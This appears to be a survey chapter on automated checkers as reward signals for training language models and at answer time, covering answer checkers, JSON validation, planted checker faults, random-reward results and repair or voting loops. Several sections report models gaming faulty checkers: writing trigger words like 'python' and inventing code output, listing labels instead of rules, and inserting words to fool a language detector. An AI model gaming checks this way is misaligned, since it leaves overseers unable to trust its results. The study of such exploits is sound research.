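With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 34.6% and quality stayed level at 4.59. The trained models beat their original versions in 40 of the 45 comparisons on written criteria. However, constraint satisfaction rose less than half as much as it did with the plain reward. On prompts that a model learned to pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the plain reward. But models trained with CALIF learned fewer constraints, and the drop may be smaller because those were the easier ones.

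### Finding an answer and comparing it

A checker that compares answers usually errs by rejecting correct ones. It has to find the answer, convert it to a standard form and decide whether it equals the stored one, and the error can happen at any of these steps.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured wrongful rejections without needing anyone to mark the answers. A program rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection of a rewritten answer is a mistake. Xin tested four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers. Two are settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and one of those reads LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas.

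| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Comparison as text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes, with no verdict |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting, and these are easy to fix. Earlier work had blamed the difficulty of reading LaTeX. The checker could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. The two Math-Verify settings gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs, so a model's reported accuracy can depend on a setting that few papers mention.

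The second checker accepted every equivalent answer it could read. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, and a training program that treats a crash as a failure would give those correct answers no reward. It also has the off-by-one fault that Gupta and Joshi describe, because it allows a relative error of 0.01% and 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much.

The 53.8% does not show that a policy would lose nearly half its rewards, because models rarely write some of these variants and Xin trained no model. Xin also tested each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different sets. On answers from real datasets, excluding the synthetic ones, the percentages ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

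### TinyV: a second look at rejected answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 model-written responses that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had rejected on problems from the Big-Math collection. Two language models rechecked each response, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and found one that the models had misjudged.

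This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that checkers reject about 14% of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, and the checker rejects a tenth of the correct ones and all the wrong ones. Then 80 of the 280 rejected answers, or about 29%, are correct. This share grows as the model gets better.

The checker most often rejected correct answers because they contained ordinary language, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. During training on hard problems, about 20% of all attempts were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the prompts, but only 35% actually had none. The other 15% gave GRPO no training signal because the checker had rejected every correct attempt.

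TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. They then trained two models with and without it:

| Model | Checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
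| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points require only 6% more computing time. But they come largely from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the first model gains 0.2 points on average and the second 1.6. The training questions were also ones on which the rule-based checker had made mistakes, which favours TinyV. However, the rule-based checker marked the other three tests, so any correct answers in unusual forms would have been marked wrong for both versions.

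Training only on questions with simple answers avoids most false rejections but can result in a weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after such training, compared with 58.6% after training on the harder-to-check questions, even though the checker made more mistakes on those.

A second checker that can only overturn rejections cannot reduce false acceptances and may add some. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues built a similar combination with an ordinary language model, which gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Some models fine-tuned to judge answers were more accurate on a fixed test set, but policies learned to exploit them during training. Simple tricks such as empty characters and garbled text worked far more often on judges that wrote out their reasoning than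 on judges that gave a direct verdict. TinyV gives a direct verdict, which may protect it.

### A valid tool call can still be wrong

JSON stores data as named fields with values, and models often use it to call tools. A model that should book a meeting for 12 May might write:

```json
{"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-05-12"}
```

A JSON schema lists the fields an object must have and the type of value each may hold, and a validator checks the object against it. If a user asks to book one date and the model writes another, such as 21 May, the object is still valid, because the schema applies to every booking and contains nothing about the user's request. To catch the mistake, a checker also needs the expected date.

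In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, which feeds a program many deliberately faulty inputs, to test how much a lax checker lets through. For each kind of task, Ray wrote one checker with typical bugs and one strict checker, then ran both on the same outputs, whose correctness was known in advance. An output that only the lax checker accepts points to a loophole.

For JSON, Ray started with a checker that tested only for the required fields, then added one check at a time. All 500 test calls were wrong, so each one the checker accepted was a false positive. The examples in the last column show each fault using the meeting on 12 May.

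| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 | Example of a call it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 | No date |
| Tool name is right | 374 | `send_email` |
| Argument values are right | 187 | 21 May |
| No extra fields | 124 | An added field that repeats the meeting daily |
| No field appears twice | 62 | Two dates, 21 May and then 12 May |
| Output is exactly one JSON object | 0 | The right call inside a sentence |

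Checking the values is not enough to catch the duplicate field. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last of two fields with the same name, so the checker tests 12 May. Another program may keep the first and book 21 May.

Checking the argument values removed the most errors, but the sizes of the steps are weak evidence about real models. The sizes are all close to 62 or a multiple of it, which suggests that Ray's test set had about the same number of calls for each kind of fault. Ray planted the bugs, and the tasks were small, with three toy tools for scheduling, email and search.

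In 98 of 100 trials, a search among fixed templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong call that the lax JSON checker rewarded. A simple learning procedure that chose among such templates earned full reward from the lax checker, but the strict checker accepted only 17.8% of its choices. These experiments did not use a language model, unlike those that train one on a checker with a planted trigger.

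### The cost of being strict

Ray's JSON experiment could not measure how often a strict checker rejects correct calls, because the test set contained none. A checker that rejected everything would also have accepted 0 of the 500 calls. For example, in one trial the real validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not read any of them.

Another comparison used 100 outputs to arithmetic problems, 40 correct and 60 wrong. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, usually because the right number appeared somewhere in the text. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct answers and no wrong ones. The ten acceptances it lost were therefore all errors, although Ray presents the drop from 50 to 40 as a sign of a drawback of strictness. The stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify, which might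 matter if the correct answers were more varied.

How strict a format rule should be depends on how the output is used. If another program reads it directly, any sentence before the JSON will break that program, so the checker should reject it. Software can also force the model to generate valid JSON, which removes the need to reward valid formatting. The values in the JSON are harder to check. "Budget review" and "Budget review meeting" are both sensible titles, but a checker that requires an exact match penalizes one of them. An exact match is the right test for the date.

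## Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers

Ray's fuzzing can find a checker's loopholes before training, but it cannot show whether a model would learn to exploit them. To test this, researchers introduce known faults into an accurate checker and train a model using the faulty version as the reward signal. They keep an accurate copy to measure how training changed the model's true accuracy.

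The errors introduced into a checker are of two basic kinds, random and systematic. A random error depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, as when a checker rejects 30% of correct answers by chance. A systematic error depends on something else about the output or the question, such as a particular word. Only systematic errors can be exploitable, because a policy can learn to write a word that triggers an error but can't influence chance.

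### How random errors shrink the reward

Suppose a checker accepts wrong outputs at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, whatever else the outputs contain. A right output then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1, so J = 0.6. Training still favours correct outputs, but the average difference in reward is 40% smaller than with a perfect checker.

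At J = 0, right and wrong outputs get the same average reward, so the reward contains no information about correctness. This is true of a coin toss, and of a checker that accepts 70% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. When J is negative, wrong outputs get a higher average reward than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems while a program flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

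| False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J closely, and a nominal J of −0.1 was enough to ruin the model. The true J in that run may have been lower, because the training software gave no reward to outputs that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives.

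Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. In their mathematical model, the policy ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, provided J is above zero. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since it stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores still differed. The result also assumes training without a KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves it closer to the starting model, however long training lasts.

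### Why false positives can cost more

Two checkers in the table have J = 0.3, but the one with only false negatives produced the better model, by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast errors disappear late in training. However, their equations predict faster late progress with a checker that has no false negatives, and that checker produced the worse model.

Another part of their analysis fits the result better. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong outputs is J/σ. Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q is the share of outputs that earn the reward. Take 1,000 outputs from the untrained model, 128 of them right:

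- **Only false negatives (b = 0.7).** About 38 right outputs earn the reward and no wrong ones do. So q = 0.038, σ = 0.19, and the gap is 0.3/0.19 = 1.56.
- **Only false positives (a = 0.7).** All 128 right outputs earn the reward, along with about 610 wrong ones. So q = 0.738, σ = 0.44, and the gap is 0.3/0.44 = 0.68.

These figures are for very large groups. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, and problems of equal difficulty, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. The order reverses once the policy gets more than half its outputs right, so by this reasoning random false positives are the more harmful error only on hard problems and early in training.

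### Flipping the reward on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated random reward errors surprisingly well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the reward on a random share of them, so that every wrong attempt at those problems earned 1 and every right one earned 0.

With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, training failed. Both results agree with the formula, which gives J = 0.2 at 40% (a = b = 0.4) and J = 0 at 50%.

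Training pushes the model toward wrong answers on the flipped questions and toward correct answers on the other 60%. The wrong answers vary from question to question, but careful working and a readable final answer help on nearly every question, so the model can still learn these habits from the 60%.

Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts also contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they replaced the answer check with a search for 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", plus a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, even though the reward ignored the answers. Accuracy then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, often without giving an answer.

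Llama-3.1-8B did not show the same tolerance and fell to 0% on the same test with 30% of questions flipped, even though J was 0.4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that training works in practice.

The harm also depends on whether the flips affect single attempts or whole questions. Lv and colleagues expected flips of single attempts to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite in a later study with GRPO. Flipping 10% of single attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. When all eight attempts at a question fail, wrongly passing one gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, while wrongly passing all eight gives no training signal.

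### Planting a trigger word

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker is easy to write for this task, and they added one faulty rule at a time. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
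| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

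The random errors lowered scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points. The systematic false negative barely lowered them, because the models stopped using the symbol. All three systematic false positives did lasting harm, and rewarding "python" destroyed the skill.

The two words had different effects because of what the models learned to write with them. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models began with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Under the "python" rule, they wrote Python code, which they could not run, and made up its output. In a published example, a model gave about −33 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

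J measured before training does not predict this. Few outputs contain the trigger at first, so the false-positive rate is low and J is close to 1. As the policy learns to produce the trigger, the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches 0. Every output then receives the reward, so training no longer favors correct calculation.

A smaller fault can do more harm than a larger one. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110. Narrowing the range to 100–110 removes half the false positives, but Egashira and colleagues found that one-sided ranges like this led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A plausible reason is that the one-sided rule trains the policy to overestimate, while errors under the two-sided rule roughly cancel.

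False negatives can also change a model's behaviour in strange ways. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the sums, but later than usual.

### Which triggers a policy picks up

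To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing it would receive from an accurate checker. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so an accurate checker would give each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A word that appears in one right and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58, while a word that appears only in two wrong attempts has one of −0.58.

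They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

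Phrases that appear alongside correct working, such as "add 776.77 to the result", become more common as correct working does, and the policy plateaus. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without ever answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the sums before it learned the phrase.

An unreliable trigger is harder to exploit. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and accuracy rose almost as it did with the exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low. But that advantage depends only on true correctness, so before training it is the same whether the trigger works every time or half the time. A fuller explanation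 is that correct answers always earn the reward, and the policy learned to produce them before it could learn to exploit an unreliable trigger.

Whether a fault affects training also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

Using the exact checker on every tenth step removed most of the harm from triggers that cause a plateau. Countering the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct answers.

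### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

The triggers above are artificial. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a fault that a designer could easily overlook. Their tasks describe some trains, say which go east and which go west, and ask for a general rule that separates them. Suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. Here are two possible answers in the logic language Prolog:

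```prolog
% A general rule: trains with a red car go east
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

% A list of labels
eastbound(train0).
```

The original checker tests only whether an answer gives each train the right label, so it accepts both. The list can't be used to label any other train, which defeats the purpose of the task.

Renaming the trains and cars before checking fixes this. If `train0` becomes `t1`, the general rule still works, but the list refers to a train that no longer exists. The same check catches disguised lists, which have the form of a rule but name individual cars.

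Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. They scored both copies' outputs with both checkers, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the original checker's score kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained on renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero.

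This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, although it comes from one pair of runs. Renaming also doesn't catch every unintended rule. If every eastbound train happens to have both a red car and a short car, a rule about short cars passes too, even if it isn't the intended rule.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks and found the same trick. GPT-5 nano listed labels in 368 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 mini did so in more than 80 when set to reason at length and in none when set to reason briefly. The larger GPT-5 did so in four. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 never did, but version 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, did so in 13. No model that they classed as trained without checkers used the trick, but this classification is partly a guess because OpenAI does not publish its training methods.

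### Unit tests that accept wrong code

A checker fault that nobody introduced deliberately can also be almost harmless. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and wrong programs often pass them. MBPP+ adds about a hundred more tests per task.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Before seeing any results, Zhang chose the main comparison and the largest gap that would count as harmless.

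The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The statistical upper limit on the harm was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. But training had improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a 0.75-point loss would be substantial relative to the gain.

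The wrong programs did not become more common during training, even in runs extended to 800 steps. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, so the loose tests mainly left existing errors uncorrected.

GRPO helps explain this because it gives a wrong program that passes the same advantage as a right one. Training therefore favors wrong programs over right ones only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. By contrast, a wrong SQL gold query also makes the checker reject right answers, so J is negative on that question whenever the policy can reproduce the mistake.

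Some of the extra reward was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Before training, a check that took little compute predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training. On flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave similar results.

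### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen result is surprising because J is 0 when a reward is pure chance, so a model should learn nothing from it.

One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama-3.1-8B. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases and Llama in 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Training on random rewards may have helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

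Another explanation is the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO. With a typical limit of 20%, an update stops pushing up a token of probability 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. A token of probability 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, so random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps with maths.

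*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, and the question is still open. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper presents a calculation that the clipping effect is too small to matter, reports gains in some other model families, and attributes those gains to the strength of the starting model.

The score before training can also be misleadingly low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, so some of the apparent learning may be the model adjusting to that format. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic test, choosing tokens less randomly raised the Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3% without any training.

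For these reasons, a rise in accuracy does not show that the model learned anything from the checker. If a new checker raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 25 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4 in the same set-up, the checker's verdicts would account for less than four points. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a random-reward baseline, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks published after the model was trained.

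### Small models, mostly Qwen and mostly mathematics

Few studies follow this advice. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Llama's failure in Lv and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of the reported tolerance for random errors is specific to Qwen.

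Egashira and colleagues repeated their main tests on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and got similar results, but the task was still arithmetic and the faults were still planted. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the same loose tests, as OLMo 3.1 seems to have done with the train puzzles after longer training.

None of these experiments introduced faults into a linter, a database or a chess engine. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of checker errors in tasks where a model takes many actions in a row, such as repairing a large program. The model has many more opportunities to encounter a trigger in such tasks.

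## Using checkers when the model answers

Unlike training questions, which can come with stored answers, a user's question has none. A linter can still list faults in new code, a parser can still test whether text is valid JSON, and a chess engine can still score a move, because none of them needs a reference answer. Execution match does need one. The database can run the model's query, but the result alone doesn't show whether the query is correct. If a manager asks how many customers bought something last year and the query returns 4,112, that number would look plausible even if the query had counted repeat buyers twice.

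Developers have found several uses for checkers that don't require a reference answer. None of them changes the model's weights.

### Sending the error back

The simplest use is a repair loop. The system runs the model's query, and if the database reports an error such as `no such column: customer_name`, the model receives the message and tries again. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested this on BIRD's development set with open models from 2023 and 2024, allowing up to two repairs per query.

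| Model | Queries sent back | Correct after repair | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 283 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 144 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 114 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 392 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77 | 21 | 1.4 |

The loop adds only about 12% to the tokens used by the largest Qwen model. It also can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it only changes queries that failed to run. But most mistakes don't cause an error. After the repairs, 95% of the largest Qwen model's wrong queries ran normally. Of the 114 queries sent back to that model, 26 became correct, about 24 still failed to run, and roughly 60 ran but returned a wrong result. A wrong result can be worse for users than an error message, because they may believe it.

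The table counts only queries that the loop repaired. Comparing a run with the loop to a run without it would have been misleading, because a model's output varies between runs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 27 answers became right and 29 became wrong between the two runs on questions where the loop repaired nothing.

*LitE-SQL* (2025) also found that repair helps on BIRD, with the largest gain from the first attempt. References to missing columns were the most common error at first but became much rarer after repair. *SDE-SQL* (2025) extends repair to queries that run but return nothing. With no error message to work from, the model writes small test queries to find the cause before revising the original. An empty result is a less reliable sign of a mistake than an error message, because it can be the right answer.

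Repair is riskier when the first answer may already be right. One explicit aim of *MIRA* (2026), a system for correcting SQL, is to leave correct queries alone. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for linters. They gave models 13,061 working programs in C++, Python and Java and the linter's warnings for them, and asked the models to remove the warnings without changing what the programs did. Each problem had 50 to 200 test cases.

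Only 68.3% of the programs GPT-5.4-mini revised still passed their tests. In those programs, the model had removed 90.4% of the warnings, after subtracting new ones it introduced. About two-thirds of all the warnings concerned style, so the gain was largely cosmetic. Automatic fixing tools removed 25.9% of the warnings, and 76.3% of their programs still passed. That pass rate is low for such tools, so the choice of tools and settings may explain some of the failures.

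If the program has tests, an easy safeguard is to run them after the edit and keep the original program if they fail. Without tests, a broken program may go unnoticed because it can still pass the linter.

### Voting on results

The system can also use the database to compare the model's answers. It samples several queries, runs them all, groups those that return the same result, and picks a query from the largest group.

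*Query and Conquer* (2025) explains why the vote should be on the queries' results instead of their text. Suppose six of 16 queries return 4,112 but are each worded differently, four identical queries return 5,380, and the other six each return a different number. A vote on the text picks the query that returns 5,380, while a vote on the results picks 4,112. The right result wins if it is more common than any single wrong one, even without a majority.

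ReViSQL, the model trained on corrected BIRD data, gains a little from voting. Zhu, Choi and colleagues sampled 16 queries per question, chose one at random from the largest group, and averaged the accuracy over five repetitions.

| Answers sampled | Cost per task | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.035 | 91.37% | 93.8% |
| 16 | $0.56 | 92.97% | 94.2% |

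The score of 92.97% supports at most rough parity with the human mark of 92.96%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9% and the human mark comes from a different set of questions. Thinking Machines presents the result as the first score above the human mark. On the first test, voting answers eight more of the 498 questions correctly for 16 times the cost, or about $33 per additional correct answer. That may be worthwhile for a figure in a financial report but not for routine queries.

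Voting barely changed accuracy in Beskorovainyi's tests. With five samples from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by 0.07 points in one configuration and rose by 0.13 in another, while voting used about five times as many tokens.

Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2025), in *GradeSQL*, compared ways of choosing among 32 queries on BIRD's development set:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
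| Choose a query that runs | 66.04% |
| Vote on results | 66.95% |
| Learned scorer | 68.90% |
| Perfect choice, if any query is right | 80.57% |

For more than one question in eight, the model had written a correct query but the vote chose a wrong one. The learned scorer is a language model trained to predict whether a query's result would match the gold result. It closed only about two points of the gap, and it may have learned some of the errors in BIRD's gold queries, since its training labels came from them.

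A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share. If most queries omit `DISTINCT`, voting selects the inflated count. The winning group can also include queries that return the right result only by coincidence. Such a query is harmless to a user who needs the number once, but a company that saves it for a monthly report may get wrong figures when the data changes.

### Linters inside coding agents

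A coding agent changes a program over many steps, so one bad edit can disrupt everything after it. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a linter into the command that their agent uses to edit files:

1. The agent names a range of lines and supplies the replacement text.
2. The linter checks the edited file.
3. If the edit is invalid, the system discards it.
4. The agent sees the error and the affected code before and after the edit, then tries again.

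With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of the 300 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 10.3% without the special edit command. Removing that command removes both the editor and the linter, so the linter accounts for only part of the gain.

*openJiuwen* (2026), a more recent agent, reports problems without discarding the edit. It uses a language server, the kind of program that underlines type errors in a code editor. After a relevant change, the system ranks the server's findings, removes duplicates, limits the number per file and in total, and adds the remaining findings to the model's next input.

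Whether to block an edit or just report a problem depends on how reliable the finding is. A Python file with a syntax error will not run, so blocking the edit is usually safe. An undefined name may be temporary. An agent that renames a function has to change its definition and its uses in separate steps, so blocking every undefined name could stop the agent at the first step. It is also better to report security warnings than to block edits because of them, since analysers often raise false alarms.

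### Rejecting chess moves

Ethan Tang tested two checks on language models' moves in 300 checkmate puzzles with 600 positions in total. The first rejected illegal moves, and the second used Stockfish to reject moves that didn't bring checkmate closer. If a move failed either check, the model received the reason and tried again, up to ten times. For comparison, Tang gave each model ten independent tries without feedback.

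| Model | Measure | Ten independent tries | Up to ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B, a general model | Gave a legal move | 50.8% | 95.3% |
| RedPajama 3B | Found a best move | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base, trained on chess | Gave a legal move | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Found a best move | 58.7% | 33.8% |

A position counted as solved if any of the ten tries was right. Both methods depend on Stockfish, because even without feedback the system would need it to identify the right try. Feedback helped the general model greatly, but the chess model did much better with ten independent tries than with feedback. Tang suggests that feedback adds less when training has already taught a model part of the information the checker provides. This doesn't explain why feedback did worse than independent tries. The growing list of rejected moves may have hurt the chess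 model by making the prompt less like its training data.

Stockfish also solved every puzzle by itself, even with 0.05 seconds per move. Using the engine directly is therefore better for someone who only wants the best move. Adding the language model requires more computation, and the filtered system still failed to find a best move in most positions.

A checker can make the model redundant only if it can produce answers as well as judge them. A chess engine can score every legal move and play the best one. A database can't write a query from a question, and a JSON validator can't determine which meeting the user wants to book. Some linters can repair simple faults without a language model, but the fixing tools in *LintEval* left about three-quarters of the warnings in place.

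In chess, the language model is useful when the user wants something the engine doesn't score. A coach might want a move that demonstrates a pin, along with an explanation for a beginner. The engine could rule out moves that lose more than half a pawn, and the language model could choose among the rest. A checker that tests only for legality also leaves the choice of move to the model.

### Allowing only valid tokens

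Constrained decoding prevents invalid output instead of rejecting it afterwards. It works while the model is writing:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. A parser tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. The system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and picks a token.

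If a JSON schema requires a number in a certain field, the model can't write a word there. The same method can enforce a regular expression, SQL syntax or a list of legal chess moves. If the model finishes its output, the output has the required form, so the system doesn't need to retry because of formatting. The content can still be wrong. For example, a schema that requires a date will accept 21 May even if the meeting is on 12 May.

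The constraint can also change the answer. Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the question is whether a contract allows early termination. Without the constraint, the model answers "yes" immediately 25% of the time and "no" immediately 15% of the time. In the other 60%, it first discusses the relevant clause and then concludes "no", so it answers "no" 75% of the time overall. The constraint removes the discussion and rescales the probabilities of the two direct answers, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.25/0.40 = 62.5%.

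Developers can avoid this by placing a free-text reasoning field before the answer, or by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final part.

A constraint can also hide a failure. Suppose an assistant has tools for scheduling, email and search, and the user asks it to cancel a meeting. An unconstrained model can reply that it has no suitable tool. If the schema requires a call to one of the three, the model has to make a wrong call unless the schema also allows "none of these".

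These examples show how constrained decoding can harm answers, but not how often it does, which depends on the model and the schema. Developers can measure the effect by asking the model the same questions with and without the constraint and comparing the content of the answers.

### The limit of trying again

If a checker rejects an answer, the system can keep sampling until the checker accepts one. The accepted answer may still be wrong, and more attempts can't remove that risk.

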